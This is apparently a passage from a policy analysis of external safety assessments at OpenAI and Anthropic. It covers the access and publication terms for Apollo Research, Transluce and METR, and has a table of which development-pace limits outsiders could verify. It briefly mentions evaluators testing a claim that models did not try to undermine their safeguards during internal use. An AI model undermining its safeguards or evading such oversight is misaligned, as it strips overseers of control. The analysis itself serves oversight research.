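The assessors may see material that few outsiders have seen, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

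*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that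 it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but fairly concludes that it doesn't meet the September promise.

### What this access could check today

These arrangements were not designed to enforce limits on pace, but they could already help to check some of them.

| Limit | What someone has to see | Whether outsiders could check it in December 2026 |
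|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval between releases | Launch dates | Yes, without special access |
| Delay to a large pretraining run | The largest jobs on the company's chips | Probably at Anthropic, but not across all of OpenAI |
| Waiting period or deployment lag | Which model helped with each research job | Spot checks at Anthropic |
| Freeze | Which model helped, and a reliable capability score | Rough spot checks at Anthropic |
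| Research compute cap | A complete account of compute | No |
| Approval based on a risk assessment | Evidence about the model and its safeguards | Partly, at both companies |

A delay like Anthropic's six-week postponement is the easiest internal limit to check, because a frontier pretraining run occupies many chips for a long time and many employees know about it. METR has already examined Anthropic's data on training compute. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers only one run, so METR could not confirm that no other run was under way.

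To check a waiting period, evaluators at Anthropic could see which models the internal tools offer to researchers and ask staff which ones they use. They would probably notice a team that openly ignored the rule, but might miss one that tried to hide its work. Anthropic's 14-day pledge would be a sensible first trial. To check it, METR would need the date on which each frontier model finished training and a list of the safety projects that Anthropic had exempted.

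Nobody outside the companies can yet verify a research compute cap. METR had planned to look at how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through the autumn study. Outsiders are therefore further from being able to enforce a compute cap than any of the other limits, although it has the largest projected delay.

OpenAI's programme is better suited to case-by-case approval. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer, and the pilot follows this design. One of the claims is that models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use. A finding against that claim would be a good reason to withdraw a model, but it would not show whether the model was too large a step beyond the last one.

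Redactions matter less for enforcement than for research, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether the company complied. METR could probably publish whether Anthropic observed its waiting period, since it could share its main conclusions about risk freely in the autumn. Transluce could not publish even that about a model OpenAI keeps internal, so the board's committee would learn of a breach involving such a model but the public would not.
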